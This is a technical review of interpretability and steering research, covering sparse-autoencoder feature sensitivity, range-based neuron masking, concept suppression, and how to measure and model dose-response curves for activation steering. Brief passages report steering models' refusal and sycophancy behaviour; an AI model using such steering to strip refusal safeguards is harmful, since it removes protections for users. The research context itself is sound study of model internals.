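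They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters then compared some of the texts that had failed to activate their feature with real examples for the same feature. The raters judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature, so poor imitation explains few of the failures.

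Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven kinds of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared. One known cause is feature absorption, in which, for example, a mathematics feature stays inactive on algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature. A larger dictionary can therefore have clearer examples for each feature, but it is less safe to assume that the feature covers the whole concept.

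These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded features that had too few active passages or whose passages often stopped activating them once shortened. This removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones.

The test also provides little evidence about the middle of the range. Ten of the 15 starting passages are top examples, and the method of choosing the other five favours strong activations. Any activation above zero then counts as a success, even if it is a hundredth of the feature's maximum. A feature could score 1.0 and still respond unreliably to looser versions of its concept.

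### Erasing a concept from part of a neuron's range

NeuronLens is the method by which Haider and colleagues ablate a neuron only within the range for one concept. They treat each coordinate of a layer's output vector as a neuron and record its activation on texts from a labelled dataset. One dataset, AG News, sorts articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. If the neuron's activations for a class have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its range for that class is

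$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

They set $\tau = 2.5$, so the range covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution. To erase a class, they select the neurons with the highest average absolute activation for it (30% of all neurons in Llama 3.2 3B and 50% in GPT-2 and BERT). They set each of these neurons to zero only when its activation lies in the range, and compare this with setting the same neurons to zero on every input. Erasure succeeds if the model fails on the target class but still recognises the others.

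The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and dataset | Target, whole neurons | Target, range only | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
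| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Masking only the range reduced the side effects by 6 to 25 points compared with masking whole neurons, with almost no loss of effect on the target. This came close to removing only the target class in GPT-2, but not in Llama, where the other classes still lost 48 to 66 points of accuracy. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other classes. Accuracy doesn't capture all of the damage, however. For GPT-2 on AG News, the probability the model gave to the correct answer on the other classes fell by 22 points with range masking, but by only 16 with whole-neuron masking.

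The improvement was clearer for general language ability, which Haider and colleagues measured with perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Llama's perplexity rose from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8 when they masked whole neurons, but only to about 8 when they masked ranges.

Part of this result is close to guaranteed. The range contains nearly all of the target's activations, so masking it should impair the target about as much as masking the whole neuron, while leaving activations outside the range unchanged. The open question is how much of the neuron's activity lies outside the range.

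### How separate are the ranges?

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, but their own measurements vary a lot. For every pair of classes, they calculated how far a neuron's two sets of activations overlap:

| Model and dataset | Cases with under 25% overlap | Cases with over 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBpedia | 86% | 4% |
| BERT, Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 67% | 9% |
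| GPT-2, Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| Llama, DBpedia | 27% | 24% |
| Llama, Emotions | 4% | 42% |

"Limited overlap" is a fair description of BERT, but not of Llama. This matches the erasure results, where Llama had the worst side effects.

A range of 2.5 standard deviations either way is also wide. Suppose two classes both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The share of the other class that falls within the target's range depends on how far apart the means are:

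| Distance between the means | Other class inside the target's range |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 93% |
| 2 standard deviations | 69% |
| 3 standard deviations | 31% |
| 4 standard deviations | 7% |

So two classes can have clearly different averages and still share most of a range. A smaller $\tau$ would spare more of the other class but also miss more of the target.

Haider and colleagues also looked at what the texts contain at different points in a range. For neuron 1525 in Llama, science and technology articles near the mean cover topics such as microprocessors. Those at the upper end also involve business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those at the lower end include one about genetically altered mice that can run like marathon racers. Someone who read only the top of this neuron's range would miss the most typical articles, which are in the middle. This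 is weak evidence because a language model picked out the themes and the paper shows only three articles for each point.

The ranges also depend heavily on labels. Any group of texts has a mean and a standard deviation, so the formula produces a range for any label, whether or not the neuron represents that concept. Researchers can check for overlap only with the other labelled classes. A sports range might look separate from business but coincide with cookery, and researchers would miss this if the dataset had no cookery articles. For Llama, Haider and colleagues kept only texts the model classified correctly. This probably removed many ambiguous texts, whose activations might have overlapped the most.

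The low perplexity needn't mean that the ranges isolate a concept, either. Haider and colleagues recorded Llama's activations when it was about to name the class. The same neurons may take different values on an ordinary Wikipedia page. In that case, range masking would leave those neurons unchanged on the page, even if the ranges covered their activations for every kind of news article.

They found a similar pattern when they steered Llama away from each news class in turn, either by adding a vector on every input or by changing only the neurons whose activations were in the class's range. Restricting the change reduced the rise in perplexity for all four classes, from 2.2–5.7 to 0.9–1.8. But accuracy on the remaining classes improved in two of the four cases and got worse in the other two.

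### Partial suppression of SAE features

SAE features are meant to separate concepts better than neurons do, so a feature's activations for different concepts should overlap less than a neuron's. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They scored each neuron and feature from 0, if its activations look the same for every concept, to 1, if its activations for different concepts don't overlap at all. On AG News, the average score was 0.37 for the model's neurons, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. A feature that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, so rarely active features may raise the SAE averages.

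They then compared five ways to suppress a concept:

- Full masking sets the selected features to zero on every input.
- Range masking sets them to zero only inside the target's range, as NeuronLens does.
- Adaptive dampening reduces activations most near the target's mean and less towards the edges of its range.
- AURA multiplies all of a feature's activations by one fixed factor, which depends on how well the feature distinguishes the target from other concepts.
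- APP, their new method, reduces each activation according to the probability that it came from the target.

For APP, they estimate how common each activation $x$ is for each concept $c_m$, treat the concepts as equally likely, and calculate the probability for the target $c$:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\sum_m p(x \mid c_m)}, \qquad x' = \big(1 - \pi(x)\big)\,x$$

The method reduces activations only within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean, where there is enough data. Suppose an activation of 5 is three times as common for sports articles as for the other three classes put together. Then $\pi$ is 0.75, and the method reduces the activation to 1.25. If another feature's activation is equally common in all four classes, $\pi$ is 0.25 and the feature keeps three quarters of its activation.

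A method's selectivity is the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the other concepts. The table shows results averaged over five datasets, with selectivity in percentage points. The SAE has 65,000 features, of which about 93 are active at a time.

| Method | Selectivity, neurons | Rise in perplexity, neurons | Selectivity, SAE | Rise in perplexity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
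| Full masking | 11 | 18.3 | 28 | 3.8 |
| Range masking | 11 | 1.3 | 31 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive dampening | 9 | 0.7 | 32 | 0.3 |
| AURA | 6 | 2.0 | 44 | 0.4 |
| APP | 16 | 0.3 | 41 | 0.2 |

On ordinary neurons, range masking and full masking are equally selective, and range masking's only clear advantage is that the model still writes normally afterwards. On SAE features, range masking is 3 points more selective than full masking, but both methods gain far more than that from switching from neurons to SAE features. These figures are averages, and results vary widely between datasets. On AG News, full masking of SAE features was as selective as APP, at 60 points. On parts of speech, its selectivity was zero because the other categories lost as much accuracy as the target.

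AURA is the most selective method on SAE features, even though it treats a feature's weak and strong activations alike. Of all the results, this one fits least well with the idea that ranges matter. Fereidouni and colleagues point out that AURA and APP both compare the target concept with the other concepts, whereas range masking uses only the target's own activations. That comparison may matter more than knowing the range, but AURA also selects features differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. Taking individual activations into account does seem to help APP preserve the model's general ability, since APP had the smallest rise in perplexity in all 25 combinations of dataset and representation.

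Every approach tended to be more selective when concepts were better separated. Across models and dictionaries, the separability score correlated at 0.77 with the average selectivity of the four partial methods and at 0.66 with the selectivity of full masking. The main results were similar for DeepSeek-R1. But this study shares several authors with NeuronLens, and both measure success on datasets where every example has a label, so neither shows that the methods would work for a concept that nobody has labelled.

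### What whole-range descriptions cost

Computation is not a serious obstacle to using the whole range. Oikarinen and Weng's method takes about 30 minutes to run SigLIP over the images once, then about 4 seconds per neuron. For text, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* estimates that describing a million features costs $200, and using 40 passages from across the range costs no more than using 40 top examples.

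Finding enough examples to cover a feature's whole range can be hard. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of the features in a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 features were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. Splitting 200 activations into ten bands leaves 20 in each, and a researcher has to keep some of those back to test the description. For rare features, a description based on a few strong examples may be the only one possible.

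People may also struggle with the middle of the range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine image models. For each unit, participants saw the nine images that activated it most and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. When the new images were also extreme, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell sharply when the new images had less extreme activations.

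One reason may be that two images from the middle of the range differ less in activation, which makes choosing between them harder. Participants may also have learned the wrong rule from the extreme images. Someone who had seen only the top images of neuron 136 would look for snow and have no reason to prefer a dog to a cat. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by changing the images people had to judge, so the result doesn't show that mid-range activations can't be interpreted. Giving participants reference images from the whole range would show how much of the difficulty comes from the examples.

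## How is a dose-response curve measured for a feature?

Ablation gives only two points on a feature's dose-response curve. To measure the rest, a researcher has to apply many doses and record the output at each one. This involves several choices, and a bad choice can hide a threshold or make one appear that isn't in the network.

### Choose a unit of dose

The simplest unit of dose is the raw coefficient, the number $\alpha$ in $x' = x + \alpha d_i$. Raw coefficients are hard to compare between models because the models' activations differ in size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that the average norm (length) of the residual stream vector was 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A coefficient of 10 is 0.6% of the norm in Qwen, 1.3% in Gemma and 29% in Llama.

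One solution is to express the dose as a fraction of the norm, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,d_i$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the added vector is always a tenth as long as the activation it changes.

Raw units can produce false results. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) steered Qwen3 models of several sizes towards concepts such as Paris. With the same raw coefficient in every model, larger models seemed easier to steer. But the added vector's length varied from 12% to 27% of the norm, with no clear relation to model size. When Wu and colleagues used fractions of the norm and chose the layer and dose on separate concepts, the trend was no longer significant, although a moderate one remained possible. Changing the outcome measure also removed the trend, so the units were not its only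 cause.

The dose can also be measured in multiples of the feature's maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues usually had to exceed the maximum to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active alongside related features, while the experimenter raises only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produces nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

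A feature's maximum activation depends on how much text the researcher has searched. If nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution, the highest of 1,000 is on average about 7.5 times the mean, and the highest of a million is about 14.4 times the mean. A high percentile would be a more stable unit.

The choice of unit can change which feature looks most powerful. Take three invented features and their half-maximal doses, meaning the doses that produce half of the full effect:

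| Feature | Norm of the stream | Feature's maximum | Half-maximal dose | Multiple of maximum | Share of norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 10% |
| B | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 25% |
| C | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 5% |

Feature A needs the smallest raw dose, B the smallest multiple of its maximum, and C the smallest share of the norm. The multiple of the maximum is the most useful measure for learning what a feature does on ordinary text. It shows that B reaches half of its effect within its ordinary range, while A must be twice as strong as its maximum in the data to reach half of its effect.

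Dividing doses by each model's norm makes comparisons between models better but still imperfect. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared half-maximal doses for steering refusals in several models. The largest dose was 479 times the smallest in raw units and 21.7 times after dividing by each model's norm.

### Choose how to impose the dose

Besides adding, clamping and ablating, a researcher can scale a feature, which multiplies its existing activation by a factor $s$:

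$$x' = x + (s - 1)\,f_i(x)\,d_i$$

This table gives the dose that each edit produces on three tokens:

| Edit | Starts at 0 | Starts at 2 | Starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Clamp to 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Scale by 2 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Ablate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clamping to 4 strengthens the feature on two of the tokens but weakens it on the one that starts at 10. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses addition to avoid this. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that clamping worked worse than addition on average. Oddly, small clamp values, like large ones, put more of the concept into the output and made the model worse at following instructions. Clamping only when the feature was below the target made no significant difference, so accidental weakening probably wasn't the main problem. *Steering LLMs?* (2026)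 still uses clamping and reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

Scaling is closest to the feature's ordinary use because it leaves inactive tokens unchanged and keeps the pattern of strong and weak activations. For the same reason, it can't be used to test what the feature would do in a text where it is normally absent.

To measure only the slope at the ordinary dose, a researcher can make a small edit in each direction. Guo and colleagues add and subtract a quarter of a standard deviation of the feature's score, then divide the difference between the two outputs by the total change in dose. This doesn't measure the effect of larger doses.

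### Choose what to measure

Logits and token probabilities change continuously and take little compute to record, but they cover only the next token. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) measures how steering changes whole answers by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every dose and using another language model to judge whether the concept is present.

The two kinds of measure can disagree. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four language models along directions for seven behaviours and chose the doses using multiple-choice questions. Another model then scored the steered models' free-form answers from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours:

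| Behaviour | Negative dose | No steering | Positive dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in the intended direction at both doses. Each behaviour had only 24 prompts, and nobody checked the scores against human ratings, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

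A third kind of outcome is damage to the model's general ability. Raj allowed each dose to cost at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three benchmarks, then tested the chosen doses on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 nonzero doses still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. But a benchmark protects only what it tests. The doses chosen under the 3-point limit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that wasn't among the three, by 10.2 points on average. (The fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.)

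Researchers also need to check that the steered text is still coherent. At one dose in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, a standard check for loops and very short answers flagged none of 96 completions. Yet only 12 had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 without steering. If a behaviour disappears at a dose like this, the model may simply be unable to write properly.

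### Pick the doses and fit a curve

Pinto requires at least five doses, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the half-maximal dose between them. Of 25 earlier pairs of dose sweeps he checked, only one met this rule.

The usual curve for a response that rises from one level to another is the four-parameter logistic:

$$E(a) = E_0 + \frac{E_{\max} - E_0}{1 + e^{-k(a - m)}}$$

Here $E_0$ and $E_{\max}$ are the lower and upper levels, $m$ is the half-maximal dose and $k$ sets the steepness. Pharmacologists often use the Hill equation instead:

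$$E(a) = E_0 + (E_{\max} - E_0)\,\frac{a^n}{a^n + D_{50}^n}$$

In the Hill equation, $D_{50}$ is the half-maximal dose, and the exponent $n$ sets the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the effect takes an 81-fold increase in dose if $n = 1$, but only a threefold increase if $n = 4$. The equation is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the dose, so it doesn't apply to negative doses.

Psychophysicists use the same equation to study perception. *Behavioral paradigm for the evaluation of stimulation-evoked somatosensory perception thresholds in rats* defines the threshold as the curve's midpoint, the strength of stimulation that a rat detects half of the time.

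Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, which is how small a dose it needs, from its efficacy, which is how large its effect can get. A measurement at one dose mixes the two. Pinto compared the effect of steering on tool-using agents with its effect in ordinary chat. In all five cases he could score, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For one Qwen model, the ratio fell from 10.05 to 0.84 as the dose rose.

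Llama-3.1-8B's half-maximal dose was higher for agents than in chat (5.9, compared with 4.8), while this Qwen model's was much lower (20.6, compared with 33.0). Comparing the two settings only at certain doses would hide these differences, because both models had ratios close to 1 at those doses.

Fitting a straight line to the scores can also hide an effect. Raj's hallucination scores were about equal at the negative and positive doses, so a line through the three points would be nearly flat, even though both doses raised the score. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem finding neurons that respond to numbers. Ranking neurons by linear correlation returned only those whose activation steadily rose or fell with the number. A method that allowed for curves also found neurons whose activation peaked in the middle of the range, in all 17 models.

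A logistic curve can't represent a reversal either. In one of Pinto's experiments on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 because the output had become incoherent. The fitted curve followed the fall instead of the rise and put the half-maximal dose at 37, which made the agent look 20 units harder to steer than the chat model. The agent looked about 4 units easier to steer when the two were compared by the dose at which the response first passed one half. Pinto excluded the case.

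To test for an abrupt change, a researcher can fit a change-point model, which has one level below some dose $\theta$ and another above it, and compare its predictions on held-out data with the logistic curve's. Because the researcher picks the $\theta$ that fits best, this model will often look good by luck. To guard against this, the researcher can simulate data from the logistic curve, fit both models to them, and see how often the change-point model outperforms the logistic curve by as much as it did on the real data. No test can locate a jump more precisely than the gap between neighbouring doses. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) deal with this by using each result to choose the next dose, so that they test doses closer and closer to the one they are looking for.

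### A smooth average can hide abrupt switches

Suppose that every prompt has its own threshold. Below it, steering has no effect, and above it the model switches completely to the steered behaviour. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, these are the averages:

| Dose | Prompts that have switched |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3.5 | 16% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6.5 | 84% |
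| 8 | 98% |

The average is a smooth curve, although no single prompt responds smoothly. At whole-number doses from 2 to 8, even a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in this curve. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises each steering curve by one slope when a line accounts for at least 90% of the variation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) fits curved models that mostly account for more than 95%. Fits this good justify using the equations to predict average responses, but they can't show whether individual responses are graded.

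Biologists know that a population's dose-response curve can look gradual even when each member responds all or nothing. *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve* credits Chester Bliss with recognizing that differences in individual susceptibility add up to a cumulative response. *Stat5 Signaling Specifies Basal versus Stress Erythropoietic Responses*, a study of red blood cell production, gives the example of hypothetical cells that each respond to a hormone all or nothing. If their thresholds vary enough, the total signal follows a Hill curve with an exponent of 1, just as it would if every cell responded gradually.

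Individual responses can reveal differences that an average curve hides. In *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally*, four simulated populations of cells had practically identical average curves, but plotting the share of cells that exceeded a fixed response level at each dose distinguished them. A researcher could do the same with prompts, using levels of 20%, 50% and 80% of the full effect. If prompts switch abruptly, all three curves will coincide, because a prompt that passes one level passes them all. If prompts respond gradually, the 20% curve will rise at lower doses than the 80% curve.

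One completion per prompt isn't enough to tell whether a dose of 5 gives each prompt a 50% chance of the steered behaviour or switches half of the prompts completely, because half of the completions would show the behaviour in either case. With ten completions per prompt, a prompt with a 50% chance would give ten identical results only about 0.2% of the time, while a prompt that had switched completely or not at all would always do so.

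McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest some steering effects are close to all or nothing. They steered models towards irrelevant topics and scored the answers from 0 to 100. For each feature, they looked for the dose at which the average score was 30, but most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed. If these scored 90 and 0, an average of 30 would mean that a third of the answers were on topic, not that a typical answer was 30% good. Pooled scores can't show whether particular prompts switched from on-topic to derailed answers or each prompt gave a mixture of both.

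An abrupt switch in the answer can also come from a gradual change inside the model. If steering slowly raises the logit of "yes" and the model always gives the likeliest answer, the answer will flip when "yes" overtakes "no". *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives this explanation for the steps in its curves, which come from forced choices between two statements. The same may be true of *SALVE* (2025), where an image classifier's accuracy on churches stays stable as suppression increases and then drops sharply. Toxicologists distinguish yes-or-no outcomes created by applying a cutoff to a continuous effect from outcomes that seem truly discrete, such as many malformations (*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*). For a model, plotting each prompt's logits usually shows whether the underlying change is gradual or abrupt.

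### Run the controls

The basic control is a random direction of the same length. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), a direction for judging answers as correct changed the relevant logit difference by 2.39 per standard deviation of dose, while random directions changed it by about 0.0001. The effect fell to 1.30 when the model had to answer A or B instead of Yes or No, and to 0.46 when the meanings of A and B were swapped. Part of the effect therefore depended on the answer format, which comparing against random directions wouldn't have revealed.

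Two directions of the same length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so Raj also matched random directions to the real ones by how much they changed predictions on unrelated prompts. The random directions' effect on the target behaviour was still close to zero, compared with an average gain of 12.4 percentage points for the real directions.

Unrelated features are a tougher comparison because the model may actually use those directions. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features of Qwen together, 7 of 72 completions contained meaningless placeholder codes. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched for size, damaged the text in other ways but produced no placeholder codes in 360 completions.

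Negative doses show whether reversing the direction also reverses the effect, as it did for sycophancy in Raj's experiment but not for hallucination. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses two to seven seeds, depending on the experiment. With two seeds, an outcome with a 50% chance will be the same for both half the time.

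The last control compares artificial doses with natural ones. A researcher could find passages where the feature's activation is naturally 6, lower it to 4 and 2, and record the outputs. They could then take similar passages where it is naturally 2 and raise it to 4 and 6. If the two curves differ at the same dose, the effect depends on what else is present, such as the related features that Templeton and colleagues think are missing when they raise only one. The curve from artificial doses may then not describe what the feature does on ordinary text.

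### Separate better judgement from readiness to act

Steering can make a model call a tool more often because it has become better at recognising when a tool is needed, or just because it has become readier to call one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate the two with signal detection theory, which comes from psychophysics. Let $H$ be the share of cases in which the model acts when it should, $F$ the share in which it acts when it shouldn't, and $z$ the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

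$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The theory calls $d'$ sensitivity, but "discrimination" avoids confusion with the sensitivity of a feature. The criterion $c$ is how much evidence the model needs before it acts, and is positive for a cautious model. Here are three invented cases, with accuracy calculated for equal numbers of each kind of example:

| Case | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
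|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 16% | 1 | +0.5 | 67% |
| Readier to act | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Better at discriminating | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |

A curve that showed only $H$ would be the same for both kinds of steering.

Dong and colleagues steered five models along a direction derived from each model's own Yes and No answers, then tested them on 600 examples, half of which called for a tool. The criterion, $c$, moved towards acting in all five. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of examples with a tool call rose from 37% to 55% and $c$ fell from +0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by 3.2 points. In three of the five models, the shift was at least three times as large as with random directions. When they extended the test to sixteen models, the criterion moved significantly towards acting in eleven, but only four passed both controls.

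These results don't independently show that steering preserves discrimination, because Dong and colleagues considered only doses that kept $d'$ within 25% of its original value. Stronger evidence comes from four models they trained to imitate steered copies of themselves, using three random seeds for each. On five other benchmarks, a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the criterion stayed within 0.02 of its original value, while the criterion moved towards acting. But when Dong and colleagues reworded their own questions so that "No" meant acting, most of the shift on those questions changed sign, so much of the apparent readiness to act was a preference for the word "Yes".

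Their results also show how a fitted curve can mislead. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and a rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3. The rate at which the models answered Yes jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. A step function predicted held-out answers as well as a logistic curve did. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined criteria, the rate never reached 50%, so the fitted curve crossed 50% at a dose where the model didn't answer Yes half the time.

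*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) studies a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Adding a direction for fear raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, and subtracting it removed all flags. Random and happiness directions had no significant effect. Adding the fear direction lowered the criterion by 1.5, but $d'$ also fell by 0.49, from 1.52. The drop in $d'$ is uncertain because the test included only 28 buildings that weren't unsafe, and the unsteered model flagged none of them. A single false alarm would have lowered the starting $d'$ to about 1.19.

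## Why does the effect of steering rise, level off or reverse?

A fitted curve shows how an effect changes with dose, but not why. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, ICML 2026) derives the curve's possible shapes mathematically. Its main result is that a word's probability can rise and then fall even if every logit changes linearly with steering strength. The probabilities of all words must add up to 100%, so a word that steering favours will eventually become less likely if steering favours another word more.

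### A language model simple enough to solve

The derivation uses a toy language model whose vocabulary is divided into separate concepts. The vocabulary in the paper's example has nine tokens: three lower-case letters, three upper-case letters and three Greek letters. Each prompt contains only one kind of letter, but the next letter can be of another kind. Each letter has one probability of coming next after prompts of its own kind and a lower one after all other prompts.

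The network is equally simple. Each prompt $j$ has its own vector $h_j$, which training can set freely, and a matrix $W$ turns that vector into logits, $W h_j$, with no attention or other layers in between. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that training is perfect, so the network reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly. This is reasonable for the toy data, because when they trained such a network, its loss reached about 1.3318, and the lowest possible value was about 1.3317.

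The steering vector $v$ is a difference of means. To get it, they average the vectors of some prompts that show the target concept and subtract the average for an equal number of prompts that don't. Because the network is linear, adding $\alpha v$ to a prompt's vector adds $\alpha M_z$ to the logit of each token $z$, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and has no effect on the probabilities. The quantity $M_z$ is

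$$M_z = \underset{\text{positive prompts}}{\text{mean}} \log p(z) \;-\; \underset{\text{negative prompts}}{\text{mean}} \log p(z)$$

We can call $M_z$ the token's shift. It is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. It depends on the prompts used to build the steering vector but not on the prompt being steered, so a given dose changes each token's logit by the same amount on every prompt.

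### Why a word becomes likelier and then less likely

Putting the new logits through the softmax gives

$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z(0)\,e^{\alpha M_z}}{\sum_y p_y(0)\,e^{\alpha M_y}}$$

and differentiating this gives the rate at which the probability changes:

$$\frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z\,\big(M_z - \bar M\big), \qquad \bar M = \sum_y p_y M_y$$

Here $\bar M$ is the average shift, weighted by the current probabilities. A word's probability rises while its shift is above this average and falls once it is below.

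The average keeps rising with dose because steering moves probability towards the words with the largest shifts. (Its rate of increase is the variance of the shifts, which can't be negative.) A word's probability therefore peaks when the average reaches that word's shift, and falls at all higher doses.

Suppose a model is completing "This morning I feel" with *fine*, *happy* or *ecstatic*. Their starting probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a vector for joy adds 0, 1 and 2 to their logits per unit of strength.

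| Strength | *fine* | *happy* | *ecstatic* | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 |
| 2.25 | 33.9% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 1.46 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 1.81 |
| 4.5 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 1.89 |

At first, *happy* gains about 8 percentage points per unit of strength. *Ecstatic* gains only 1.9, even though its logit rises twice as fast, because it starts from a much lower probability. *Happy* peaks at about 32% at a strength of 2.25, where the average shift reaches 1, the same as its own. By 4.5 it has fallen back to 9%. An experimenter who compared only strengths of 0 and 4.5 would conclude that steering towards joy has no effect on the word *happy*.

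Each unit of steering strength raises the log of the probability ratio between *ecstatic* and *happy* by exactly 1. There is no threshold, and nothing reverses in the logits.

The prompt affects both how high the peak is and the strength at which it occurs. If *ecstatic* had started at 0.01% and *fine* at 90.99%, *happy* would have peaked at about 82%, at a strength of about 4.6. The same strength can therefore be too weak for one prompt and past the peak for another, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues take as a reason to adapt the strength to the prompt.

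As the steering strength increases, words with the largest shift keep becoming more likely, because the average shift never exceeds theirs, and words with the smallest shift keep becoming less likely. Every other word's probability has exactly one peak, which may be at a negative strength. If a word's shift is below the average before any steering, increasing the strength from zero only makes the word less likely.

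Words outside the target concept have smaller shifts than words inside it, so their probabilities always peak at lower doses. This suggests a useful middle range of doses, where off-target words are already becoming less likely but a few words with extreme shifts don't yet dominate.

### A concept can rise while its words fall

If we count *happy* and *ecstatic* together as joy, the probability of joy rises from 10% without steering to 57% at a strength of 2 and 97.5% at a strength of 4. The combined probability never falls, even though the probability of one of the two words does.

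In general, if $F$ is the total probability of a concept's tokens,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\frac{F}{1-F} = \bar M_{\text{inside}} - \bar M_{\text{outside}}$$

where the two averages are over the tokens inside and outside the concept. For the target concept, the difference is always positive. If it were also constant, $F$ would follow a logistic curve exactly. In the joy example it grows from 1.1 to about 1.9 as *ecstatic* replaces *happy*, so the curve is still S-shaped but gets steeper than a logistic curve would.

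Other concepts can fall from the start or can rise first. To see this with the nine letters, suppose that each letter has a 30% probability after a prompt of its own kind and about 1.7% after any other prompt. The positive prompts are lower-case and the negative ones upper-case. The shifts are then 2.9 for lower-case letters, −2.9 for upper-case letters and 0 for Greek letters. Steering an upper-case prompt gives these totals:

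| Strength | Upper case | Greek | Lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 44.7% | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The Greek letters' share doubles, falls back to its starting value at a strength of 1, and then approaches zero. The same happens to any off-target concept that contains none of the tokens with the largest or smallest shifts. According to one sentence in the paper, such a concept settles back at its unsteered value, but the theorem's limit formula gives zero. In a February 2026 talk on *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Garreau also described this curve as a bump.

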